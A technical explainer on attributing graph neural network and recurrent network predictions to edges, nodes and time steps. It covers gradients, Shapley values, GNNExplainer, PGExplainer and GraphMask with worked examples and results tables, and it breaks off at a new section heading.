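# Explaining graph neural networks and recurrent networks: attribution to nodes, edges, subgraphs and time steps

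## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to a graph or a sequence?

Feature attribution, a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, gives each part of an input a numerical score for how much it contributed to one prediction by a neural network. For a photograph, the parts are pixels, and the scores are usually shown as a heatmap. Researchers developed most of the standard methods on images and tables of data, where an input is a list of numbers of fixed length. Many inputs have more structure. A molecule is a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a social network is a graph with people as nodes and friendships as edges. A sentence or a hospital record is a sequence, so its order matters. For these inputs, the parts worth scoring include edges, groups of nodes and moments in time, and we need to define carefully what it means for one of them to contribute to a prediction.

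### The two kinds of network

Graph neural networks (GNNs) make predictions from graphs. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it (for an atom, its element), and each layer of the network recomputes that list from the node's own state and the states of its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing designs were versions of one scheme, message passing:

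$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = U\Big(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \sum_{w \in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(\ell)}, h_w^{(\ell)}, e_{vw}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the state of node $v$ after $\ell$ layers, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ describes the edge between $v$ and $w$, such as the type of a bond. The function $M$ computes a message and $U$ computes an updated state. The network learns both functions in training. Each layer carries information one edge further, so after $K$ layers a node's state summarises everything within $K$ edges of it, as Tanis, Giannella and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers*. The prediction may concern a single node, a possible edge between two nodes, or the whole graph. For a whole-graph prediction, a readout function pools the final states of all the nodes.

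A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The same function $f$ applies at every step, and whatever the network retains of the past has to fit into $h_{t-1}$. The best-known recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory). It keeps a separate memory, the cell state $c_t$, and controls it with three gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The input gate $i_t$ scales what enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ scales what stays from the step before, and the output gate $o_t$ scales what leaves it. In the usual form, which Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, set out,

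$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the candidate new content, $y_t$ the output, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. All three gates depend on the current input and on the previous output. When Arras and colleagues wrote, LSTMs led the field in speech and language. Transformers have since taken over most of that work.

### The general-purpose tools

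Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution of a prediction $F(x)$ as a list of numbers, one per feature, relative to a baseline input $x'$. They argue that people blame something on a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For a network, the baseline represents the absence of the cause, and it could be a black image or a sentence whose word vectors are all zero.

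The gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. Gradient×input multiplies that rate by the feature's value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient ranks the second investment far higher, at 10 against 1.05. But if someone invests 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second, gradient×input attributes 1,050 to the first and 100 to the second, which are the amounts they contribute to the total.

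Both tools fail where the network's response has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$, the only input, gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

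$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property with the name completeness. In the example $x$ receives exactly 1.

Occlusion is cruder and needs no gradient: set one feature to its baseline value, run the network again, and record the drop in output. The drop depends on which other features are present, and the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, deals with that by averaging over all the possibilities. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and $n$ for the number of features. In the form that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use,

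$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Shapley values also sum to the difference between the prediction and the output with nothing present.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It starts with the prediction score as the "relevance" of the output neuron and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each one fed in:

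$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $k$. Every neuron passes on as much as it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the input scores sum to the prediction. This is the conservation property. In practice biases, and a small stabilising term in the denominator, absorb some of the total. Ancona and colleagues prove that in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, this basic rule gives the same scores as gradient×input.

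Attribution methods can disagree even when each is computed correctly. Take the output $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credit $x_1$ with the whole output of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each feature one half. Occlusion gives each a full 1, because removing either brings the output to zero, so the scores add up to twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer here is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that the one that often matters most is what it means for a feature to be absent. It is hard to find a neutral definition of absence for a graph or a sequence.

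### What changes when the parts are edges

As an example, a graph has three nodes in a row, A – B – C, with features 1, 2 and 3. The network has two layers, and each layer sets a node's new state to the sum of its neighbours' old states. The prediction to explain is the final state of A.

```
graph:   A --- B --- C        features: A=1, B=2, C=3

input          layer 1         layer 2

A=1 ----\
         >----> B=4 ---------> A=4
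C=3 ----/
```

A's only neighbour is B, so A ends with whatever B held after the first layer, 1 + 3 = 4. (B's own feature reaches A in the first layer, and this rule then discards it. Most real GNNs let a node keep something of its own state.)

To attribute the output of 4 to individual edges, we could use gradients, but a gradient can only be taken with respect to something that varies smoothly, and an edge is either present or absent. The usual workaround is to give each edge a weight, equal to 1 in the actual graph, and multiply the messages on that edge by it. With weight $p$ on A–B and $q$ on B–C, the output is $p(p \cdot 1 + q \cdot 3) = p^2 + 3pq$. The square appears because A's feature crosses the same edge twice, to B in the first layer and back to A in the second. The output is therefore not linear in $p$, even though every step of the network is linear in the features. *Explaining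 GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can happen even in a linear GNN. The weighted output can also be hard to interpret. At $p = 0.5$ and $q = 1$ it is 1.75, but if the edge represents a chemical bond, it is unclear what half a bond would mean.

| Method | A–B | B–C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients, from a graph without edges | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
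| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The gradient gives A–B more than the entire output. Occlusion counts C's contribution of 3 twice, once for each edge it crosses. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both sum to 4, but they agree here only because the example is small. With a third layer, some paths cross one edge twice and another once, which produces terms like $p^2q$. Integrated gradients split such a term two to one, while Shapley values split it evenly. Integrated gradients also require evaluating the model on graphs with fractional edges. Shapley values use only graphs in which each edge is either present or absent, but the number of subgraphs doubles with every edge and exceeds a billion at thirty edges.

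Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), who introduced the first general explainer for GNNs in *GNNExplainer*, thought these difficulties ruled out gradients. They argued that a gradient on an adjacency matrix can be very large over a very small interval, and so mislead about the effect of removing an edge. Their conclusion was probably too strong, since He and colleagues, reviewing several comparisons, describe gradient-based saliency maps as a consistently strong baseline that often beats more elaborate methods. Ying and colleagues also objected that some edges matter only together, which is just as much a problem for occlusion. If a label depends on whether a node lies on a cycle, no single edge of the cycle has a contribution that can be added to those of the others.

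Deleting an edge also changes every state further along and, in many GNNs, the weights of the remaining edges. In the graph convolutional network, one of the most common designs, the message from $w$ to $v$ carries the factor $1/\sqrt{\deg(v)\deg(w)}$ in the form that Gilmer and colleagues give, where the degree of a node is its number of neighbours. In the three-node graph that factor is about 0.71 on both edges, and the output at A becomes 2, of which 1.5 comes from C and 0.5 from A itself. Deleting B–C leaves B with one neighbour fewer, so the factor on A–B rises to 1 and the output is 1. Occlusion therefore scores B–C at 1, although the edge had carried 1.5, because the deletion also doubled A's own contribution from 0.5 to 1.

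One way to avoid the double use is to treat each layer's copy of an edge as a separate object. In the unnormalised example, A–B then scores 1 in the first layer and 4 in the second, and B–C scores 3 in the first. The scores within each layer sum to 4. He and colleagues prove that this holds for any linear GNN, and that gradient and occlusion then coincide. The result does not carry over to nonlinear networks, because removing an edge can switch neurons on or off, and a neuron that is off has a zero gradient regardless of the effect the edge could have had. Another drawback is that a reader who asks about one bond gets a separate score for each layer.

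### What changes when the parts are steps in time

For a sequence, suppose the network halves its state at each step and adds the new input, $h_t = \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} + x_t$, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1.

```
x1=4        x2=2        x3=1
  |           |           |
  v           v           v
h1=4 -----> h2=4 -----> h3=3
      x 1/2       x 1/2
```

The final state is 3, and each input contributes exactly 1. The first input was the largest, but the network has halved it twice. An early input reaches the output only through every later state, and in this network an input ten steps back would keep less than a thousandth of its value. Arras and colleagues describe the same tendency in ordinary recurrent networks, where recent inputs have more influence. They contrast it with the LSTM, whose memory preserves both old and new inputs as long as the forget gate stays close to 1. A faithful attribution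 should reproduce a bias towards recent inputs when the network has one.

Gates make it harder to divide credit among the inputs. Suppose the factor of one half at step 2 is a forget gate that responds to $x_2$ and would be 1 without it. Removing $x_2$ takes away the 1 it supplied but also raises what survives of $x_1$ from 1 to 2. The final state is still 3, so occlusion gives $x_2$ a score of zero, even though $x_2$ both added to the memory and erased half of what was there. A rule like LRP's, which divides a sum among its terms, has no obvious way to divide a product between the gate and the value it multiplies. Integrated gradients do apply, but they need more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 gradient evaluations for an LSTM translation system, compared with the 20 to 300 they usually found enough, and they attributed the increase to how nonlinear the network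 was.

Unlike an image classifier, a network that reads a sequence in one direction can base its prediction at step $t$ only on inputs up to $t$. In the example above, the state at step 2 is 4, with 2 from each of the first two inputs and none from $x_3$, which the network has not yet read. A method that gives $x_3$ a nonzero share of that prediction is therefore wrong, and we can tell without inspecting the network's weights. Because the available inputs change at each step, a network with an output at every step needs a separate attribution for each output.

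### Paths through the computation graph

Graph neural networks and recurrent networks both compute in a fixed order, even though a GNN's input may be a social network full of cycles and a recurrent network feeds its state back into itself. Drawn out layer by layer or step by step, as in the two diagrams, each calculation becomes a computation graph in which every arrow points forward, so there are no cycles. For GNNs, He and colleagues define this graph formally, with one copy of a node for each layer where it is used. Arras and colleagues note that recurrent networks unfolded in time are also acyclic graphs, and that relevance propagation can in principle run on them.

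Because there are no cycles, the influence of an input breaks up into a finite number of paths, and by the chain rule the gradient is a sum over them:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_u} = \sum_{\text{paths from } u \text{ to the output}}\ \prod_{\text{steps on the path}} (\text{local derivative})$$

In the graph example, the paths are A→B→A, which carries 1, and C→B→A, which carries 3. In the sequence, each input has a single path. In a linear network, multiplying each path's product by the feature at its start gives values that add up to the output. With gates, the gradient formula still holds, but the factor on one path depends on what arrived along another, as the forget-gate example showed.

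The computation graph also shows which inputs cannot have affected a prediction. A node three edges away has no path to the prediction of a two-layer GNN, just as a future input has no path to a present state. In practice, graphs and sequences differ in the number of paths. If every node has ten neighbours, a three-layer GNN has a thousand paths into each node's prediction, so most graph explainers must group paths that share an edge, start at the same node, or stay inside the same subgraph.

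### What an explanation claims

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people take to be the right reason. Tanis and colleagues ask for something like both, explanations that users can understand and that match how the model actually reasons, but an explanation can't be both faithful and plausible when the model is right for a bad reason. Suppose a GNN classifies molecules as toxic because they contain an atom that happened to be common among the toxic molecules in its training data. A faithful explanation would point to that atom, which a chemist would find odd. An explanation that pointed to the chemical group that actually causes toxicity would seem right to the chemist but hide the model's flaw.

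This makes explanations hard to test. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a test for images that measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object. When they applied their method to a picture of a cabbage butterfly, it also marked the leaf the butterfly sat on. This lowers the score, even though the network may well have used the leaf. They also doubt tests that delete the top-scoring pixels and check whether the output falls, since it may fall only because the training data contained no such images. The same doubt applies to a test that deletes half the bonds in a molecule.

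An attribution may claim that part of the input is sufficient, meaning the prediction stays the same when only that part remains, or necessary, meaning the prediction changes when that part is removed. Suppose the three-node network predicts "yes" when the output at A exceeds 2. The full graph gives 4, so the prediction is yes. Without A–B the output is 0, so A–B is necessary, but with A–B alone it is 1, so A–B is not sufficient. Now add a fourth node D, with the feature 0 and edges to A and C. The output doubles to 8. The route through B is sufficient, since it still yields 4, but it is no longer necessary, because the route through D also yields 4. Ying and colleagues use both ideas. They search for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction, but illustrate importance with a node whose removal would make the prediction much less probable. On a graph with redundant routes, searching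 for a sufficient part and searching for a necessary one give different results.

An attribution explains one prediction by one network. As Sarpong and Commey stress, it becomes a causal claim about the world only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. Other methods aim to describe the model as a whole. Tanis and colleagues cite one, GCFExplainer, that looks for a few graphs which can serve as near-miss counterexamples for many inputs at once. This difference in scope is easy to underrate on a graph, where one edge can contribute to many predictions. Ying and colleagues therefore objected to using attention weights (learned edge weights in some GNNs) as explanations, since those weights are the same whichever node's prediction is being explained. In the three-node graph, the final state of C is 4, the same as that of A. The Shapley values for A were 2.5 for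 A–B and 1.5 for B–C; for C they are 0.5 and 3.5. Averaging them into a single ranking for the whole network gives 1.5 and 2.5, which puts B–C first even though A–B has the larger value for A.

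## Which edges did a graph network use, judged by masking them?

Occlusion misses edges that matter only together, and Shapley values take too long on large graphs. A compromise is to give every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust all the weights at once, by gradient descent, until a small part of the graph yields the prediction. The set of weights is called an edge mask. Ying and colleagues built GNNExplainer on this idea, and He and colleagues count it among the most influential explainers for graphs. (An explainer is a method that produces explanations, here for a network that someone has already trained.)

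### From mutual information to an edge mask

Suppose a one-layer linear GNN scores a node by its number of red neighbours minus its number of blue ones. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score into the probability of the class "more red". A node with three red, one blue and two grey neighbours has a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88.

GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph $G_S$ of the node's computation graph, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

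$$\max_{G_S} MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\ X = X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one class has probability 1. The trained network does not change, so $H(Y)$ is constant and the search minimises the second term, which is the uncertainty left when the network receives only $G_S$. In the example, the whole neighbourhood gives an entropy of 0.37 (using natural logarithms). The three red edges alone give a score of 3, a probability of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.19, so they are the better explanation.

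Taken literally, this objective can be met by confidence in any class. Suppose a network predicts the majority colour among a node's neighbours, and a node has four red neighbours and three blue ones. If the explanation is limited to three edges, keeping the three blue edges leaves as little entropy as keeping three red ones, even though it reverses the prediction. In practice, GNNExplainer avoids this problem by minimising a loss for the specific class being explained.

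The method also has to avoid searching through every subgraph. Ying and colleagues treat the explanation as a random graph in which each edge is present independently with its own probability. They then replace the average loss over these random graphs with the loss on the average graph, in which each edge has a weight equal to its probability. They justify this step by Jensen's inequality, assuming that the loss is convex, but admit that it isn't for neural networks. They also call the new quantity an upper bound on the old one, but for a convex function it is a lower bound, so minimizing it doesn't guarantee a low average loss. In the example, with every probability at one half, the average graph has a loss of 0.31, while the random graphs have an average loss of 0.41. The support for the step is therefore empirical, since Ying and colleagues found that it often led to good explanations.

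The edge weights are $\sigma(M)$, where $M$ is a matrix of unrestricted numbers, and they multiply the adjacency matrix $A_c$ of the computation graph. The main loss is the cross-entropy for the predicted class $y$:

$$\min_M\ -\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\ X = X_c\big)$$

Nothing here rewards a small explanation, so GNNExplainer adds two penalties. Write $\omega_{ij}$ for the weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$, and $\Omega$ for all the weights together. In the usual implementation, as He and colleagues give it, the penalties are

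$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} + \beta H(\Omega), \qquad H(\Omega) = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)} \big[\omega_{ij}\log \omega_{ij} + (1-\omega_{ij})\log(1-\omega_{ij})\big]$$

The first penalty is proportional to the total weight. The second is highest when the weights are one half, so it pushes them towards 0 or 1.

In the example, the weights start at about 0.5, which gives a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73. The slope of the cross-entropy is then −0.27 for each red edge, +0.27 for the blue edge and 0 for the grey ones. Descent moves against the slope, so the red weights rise and the blue weight falls. Without the size penalty, the grey weights would stay at 0.5. The penalty adds a slope of $\alpha$, which Ying et al. set to 0.005. This slope is small, but nothing opposes it, so the grey weights drift down to zero. The entropy penalty has no slope at exactly 0.5. He et al. show that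 it only speeds up each weight's movement in the direction of its first step, as long as the slope from the other terms keeps its sign.

GNNExplainer also learns a mask for node features, one list $F$ that applies to every node in the explanation. Multiplying a feature by zero makes no difference if its value is already close to zero, however much the network relies on it. To deal with this, the method replaces masked features with values drawn from the data:

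$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

where $Z$ is a random draw from the feature values that occur among the nodes. With $F = 1$ the feature keeps its true value, and with $F = 0$ it takes the random one. If the feature matters, the random values disturb the prediction and the descent pushes $F$ back up.

After 100 to 300 rounds of gradient descent, the mask still assigns a fraction to each edge. To turn it into a subgraph, Ying and colleagues drop the edges below a threshold and keep the connected piece that contains the explained node. They use the highest threshold that leaves a piece of at least a chosen size. For synthetic graphs, they chose the size of the small pattern they had planted to determine the labels, and for real graphs they chose 10. The user therefore decides how large the explanation is. For predictions about a whole graph, they keep the largest connected piece, so the explanation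 for a molecule with two separate toxic groups could include only one of them.

The formula puts the weights on the adjacency matrix, but PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph networks, puts them on the messages. The two approaches differ in a graph convolutional network, where changing the adjacency matrix can also change the degree factors. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) compared GNNExplainer under both kinds of mask on synthetic graphs, molecules and Reddit threads. The difference between their results varied in size, and sometimes in sign, across datasets and architectures. Results reported for "GNNExplainer" may therefore come from methods that behave differently.

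### GNNExplainer and the sign of the gradient

In the example, the descent ends with weight 1 on the red edges and weight 0 on the blue and grey edges. The mask therefore doesn't distinguish the blue neighbour, which was evidence against the class, from the grey neighbours, which were irrelevant. A bank clerk shown such a mask for a loan decision could not tell which facts counted against the applicant and which had no effect.

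He and colleagues explain why this happens. They prove that for a network with one linear layer and two classes, the mutual information is highest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges whose contribution to the score is positive. For deeper networks, they consider one edge at a time and prove that its best weight is 1 if the score rises throughout as the weight goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if the score falls throughout. This is because the probability of the class rises and falls with the score. Under these conditions, the weight GNNExplainer gives an edge depends on the sign of the edge's gradient but not its size, so an edge that adds 0.1 to the score ends with the same weight as one that adds 10.

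They then used cosine similarity to compare GNNExplainer's masks with a rule that needs much less computation, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional and 0 when they do not overlap. In the first test, the red/blue task on graphs of 2,000 nodes with 10 red and 10 blue, the average similarity was 0.998. They had chosen settings to match the theory, with no entropy penalty and a smaller size penalty than usual, so this result confirms the proof more than it tests the method in ordinary use.

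The second, harder test used a four-layer nonlinear network to predict how many steps separated a node from the nearest infected one, in random graphs of 1,000 nodes with 50 infected. With the library's default settings, the similarity was 0.85. This figure needs a baseline, because a mask that keeps every edge also resembles the positive gradients to some degree. In the node with six neighbours, where three gradients are positive, such a mask would have a similarity of 0.71. He and colleagues included two baselines in their comparison, a keep-everything mask and a random mask.

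The theory also suggests a way to recover the missing negative evidence, which is to run GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target and subtract the second mask from the first.

| Edge | Gradient of the score | Mask for "more red" | Mask for "more blue" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each red | +1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| blue | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| each grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the red/blue task, the differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. This supports the remedy, but it also suggests that the remedy may be unnecessary, since a single gradient computation gives nearly the same result as two optimisations. With more than two classes, there is no single opposite class. When He and colleagues added green nodes as a third class, the gradients for "red" no longer marked the other colours as negative, because the network could learn the evidence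 for each class separately.

It is less clear how far the result extends. The proofs cover mostly linear networks with two classes, and they treat each edge separately, while GNNExplainer adjusts all the weights together. In the three-node graph A – B – C, whose output was $p^2 + 3pq$, the slope for the edge B–C is $3p$, which falls to zero if the weight $p$ on A–B does. An explanation that considers B–C alone cannot capture this dependence. The condition that the gradient keeps a constant sign can also fail. He et al. tested this by lowering edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05, in three architectures with one to five layers. Only a small percentage of the gradients changed sign for predictions about nodes, but almost all of them did for predictions about whole graphs.

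In many of those cases, the masks still resembled the positive gradients. He and colleagues conjecture that the penalties settle the doubtful edges much as the gradient at full weight would, but the proof does not cover this. Plain gradients also beat GNNExplainer on some real datasets, and they suggest this may be because GNNExplainer ignores the size of gradients.

### One small network for many graphs

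GNNExplainer starts again from nothing for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, proposed to train one small network that produces masks for any number of predictions. Their method, PGExplainer, runs the trained GNN and takes the final state $\mathbf{z}$ of each node. For an edge between $i$ and $j$, the small network reads the two end states and returns a score $s_{ij}$. If the prediction concerns a node $v$, it also reads the state of $v$, so that an edge's score can differ from one explained node to the next:

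$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([\mathbf{z}_i;\ \mathbf{z}_j;\ \mathbf{z}_v]\big)$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network. In training, PGExplainer draws random masks according to the scores, with $\epsilon$ a random number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + s_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the weights are to 0 or 1. As $\tau$ approaches zero, an edge with a score of 2 gets weight 1 with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ and weight 0 otherwise. At higher temperatures its weight falls between 0 and 1, so the small network can learn by gradient descent. Luo and colleagues lowered $\tau$ from 5 to 2 during training and found that these fairly high values worked well. The loss sums the cross-entropy over all the training predictions, with several random masks for each.

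GNNExplainer uses cross-entropy to make the predicted class as probable as possible, whereas PGExplainer uses it to reproduce the original probabilities. For the node with six neighbours, PGExplainer's loss is therefore lowest, at 0.37, when the masked graph also gives 0.88. The three red edges at full weight push the probability above this and raise the loss to 0.41. The blue edge disappears here too once there is a penalty on size, because a total weight of 2 on the red edges already gives the right score, and keeping the blue edge would require more red weight to offset it.

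PGExplainer's main advantage over GNNExplainer is speed. Once trained, it goes through the edges of a new graph once, whereas GNNExplainer goes through them in every round of its optimisation. Luo and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 108 times. They left out the time needed to train PGExplainer, arguing that a handful of training predictions already gave fairly good results. That is reasonable for someone explaining thousands of predictions, but misleading for someone explaining three. PGExplainer has no mask for node features, which Luo and colleagues leave to existing methods.

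Sharing one explainer network across many graphs also changes the explanations. Luo and colleagues give an example from a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. GNNExplainer returned carbon rings, which occur in both classes, and part of a nitro group (NO₂). PGExplainer, trained on many molecules, returned the nitro groups. A chemist would prefer the second answer, but it is weaker evidence about what the GNN computed for that molecule, because an explainer that learns what is common to many predictions will tend to miss a reason specific to one. The synthetic tests could not reveal this weakness, because every graph in a class contains the same planted pattern.

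### A gate for every message

Both methods give an edge one weight for the whole network. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, gave each edge a separate gate in each layer. Their method, GraphMask, does not delete the message $m$ from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $k$ when the gate $z$ is closed, but puts a learned constant $b$ in its place:

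$$\tilde m^{(k)}_{u,v} = z^{(k)}_{u,v}\, m^{(k)}_{u,v} + \big(1 - z^{(k)}_{u,v}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

They replaced messages with a constant because a GNN can become unstable when a node has far fewer neighbours than in training, and the constant keeps the number of messages the same. A closed gate therefore means that the network did not need the content of the message, though it may still have needed some message to arrive.

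A small network decides whether each gate is open. It reads the states of the two nodes and the message between them, all of which the GNN itself had available at that point, and it never reads the later layers or the prediction. GraphMask trains this network over a whole dataset by minimising the number of open gates, subject to a limit $\delta$ on how far the output may move:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\pi,\, b}\ \sum_{G} \Big[\#\{\text{open gates}\} + \lambda\,\big(D[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)] - \delta\big)\Big]$$

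Here $\pi$ stands for the parameters of the small network, $D$ measures the difference between the original output $f(G)$ and the masked one, and $\lambda$ grows while that difference exceeds the limit. Gates can close completely, which matters because even a weight of 0.01 lets through information that later layers can amplify.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained on many graphs mainly to avoid a fault they call hindsight bias. A search that already has the answer can find a few edges that yield it, even if the network used many more. They tested this with a star-shaped graph with coloured edges. A one-layer GNN learned to tell perfectly whether edges of one given colour outnumbered those of another. To do so it must count every edge of both colours, so those edges are the correct explanation. Precision is the share of returned edges that are correct, recall is the share of correct edges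 that are returned, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the largest removable set | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained over many graphs | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

When the answer was yes, GNNExplainer and the exhaustive search kept a single edge of the winning colour, which is enough because one outnumbers zero. When the answer was no, they could drop every edge. These explanations correctly show what suffices for the prediction, but they describe poorly how the network reached it. GraphMask did no better than 41.2 when fitted to one graph at a time, so the improvement comes mainly from the shared training and not from the gates.

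In He and colleagues' red/blue task, GNNExplainer kept all the red edges, which seems to contradict this result. The size penalty probably accounts for the difference. For a node with twenty red neighbours and no others, the cross-entropy pushes each weight up with strength $1 - P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability, and the penalty pushes it down with strength 0.005. The two balance at $P = 0.995$, when the red weights add up to about 5.3. Both terms depend only on this total, not on how it is spread over the twenty edges, and an entropy penalty favours concentrating it on about five of them. The explanation would then show five important neighbours and fifteen irrelevant ones, although the network treated all twenty alike. If there are only a few red neighbours, or the penalty is very small, the weights never reach this balance and all the red edges stay.

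Schlichtkrull and colleagues also applied GraphMask to networks in real use, for which nobody knows the correct explanation. One answered questions using information from several documents, by running a three-layer GNN on a graph of the people, places and things mentioned in them. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell by 0.4%. In two networks that label who did what to whom in a sentence, it kept 4% and 16% of the messages, and performance fell by less than 1%. Training GraphMask five times from different random starts gave fairly consistent gates, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.65 and 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

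In the question-answering network, removing all the messages in the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26%, against 7% for the top layer, which gives an independent check on the explanations. Most of the edges GraphMask kept were in the bottom layer, but GNNExplainer placed only 4.3% of its total weight there, and GraphMask fitted to single graphs placed only 0.4% of its kept edges there. GraphMask's agreement with this check is better evidence for it than the small loss in accuracy, since a misleading explanation could also preserve accuracy.

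GraphMask also has drawbacks. It needs a dataset to train on, and it returns a separate result for each edge at each layer, although these per-layer results make it possible to trace routes through the network.

### Losing the direction of edges

Many graphs have directed edges, such as payments from one account to another or citations from one paper to an earlier one. Researchers often discard the direction before training a GNN by adding a reverse edge for every edge, because the theory behind graph convolutional networks requires a symmetric adjacency matrix. Suppose A pays B, B pays C, and C pays A. The money has moved in a loop, which may be a sign of laundering. If instead A pays both B and C, and B pays C, there is no loop. Adding reverse edges turns both cases into the same triangle, so no mask on it can show an investigator which way the money went.

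In *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Sun, Li and Dong (2025) measured the effect. They prepared two versions of each graph, one with reverse edges added and one with a normalisation that preserves direction. They trained a graph convolutional network on each version and explained its predictions with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Some graphs were standard synthetic ones without directions. Others, named DiLink, consisted of two parts joined by one-way or two-way edges. They scored the explanations by AUC, the probability that an edge from the expected explanation ranks above an edge from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

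| Graphs | GNNExplainer, direction dropped | GNNExplainer, direction kept | PGExplainer, direction dropped | PGExplainer, direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLink-Motif | 0.793 | 0.914 | 0.778 | 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.769 | 0.895 |
| BA-Shapes (undirected) | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| Tree-Cycles (undirected) | 0.948 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

Keeping edge direction raised the scores by about 0.12 to 0.13 where direction mattered and made little difference elsewhere. Sun and colleagues had no expected explanations for five real networks of citations and products, so they checked how the prediction changed when they kept or removed the explanation. Keeping the direction did better in 14 of 20 comparisons, dropping it did better in 5, and 1 was a tie.

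The design leaves open whether the loss occurs in the network or in the explainer, because Sun and colleagues trained a new network on each version of the graph. A network trained without the directions may rely on the wrong edges, and an explainer that correctly identified those edges would score badly on this test. According to the paper's theorem, the best subgraph of the directed graph carries at least as much information about the label as the best subgraph of the symmetric one, because the symmetric graph can be computed from the directed one but not the reverse. The theorem does not settle where the loss occurs, since it does not imply that GNNExplainer or PGExplainer will find the better subgraph. In either case, someone tracing payments has reason to keep the edge directions, because neither the network nor the explainer can recover them once they are removed from the data.

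## How can a graph prediction be traced back along paths?

An edge mask shows which connections affected a prediction, but not the route that information took along them. For example, someone tracing payments may want to know whether a prediction about one account depended on another account two transfers away, and which intermediary linked them. Methods that work backwards from the prediction can recover such routes because each layer moves information along one edge, so each step back through the layers follows one edge back through the graph.

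### Scores borrowed from image classifiers

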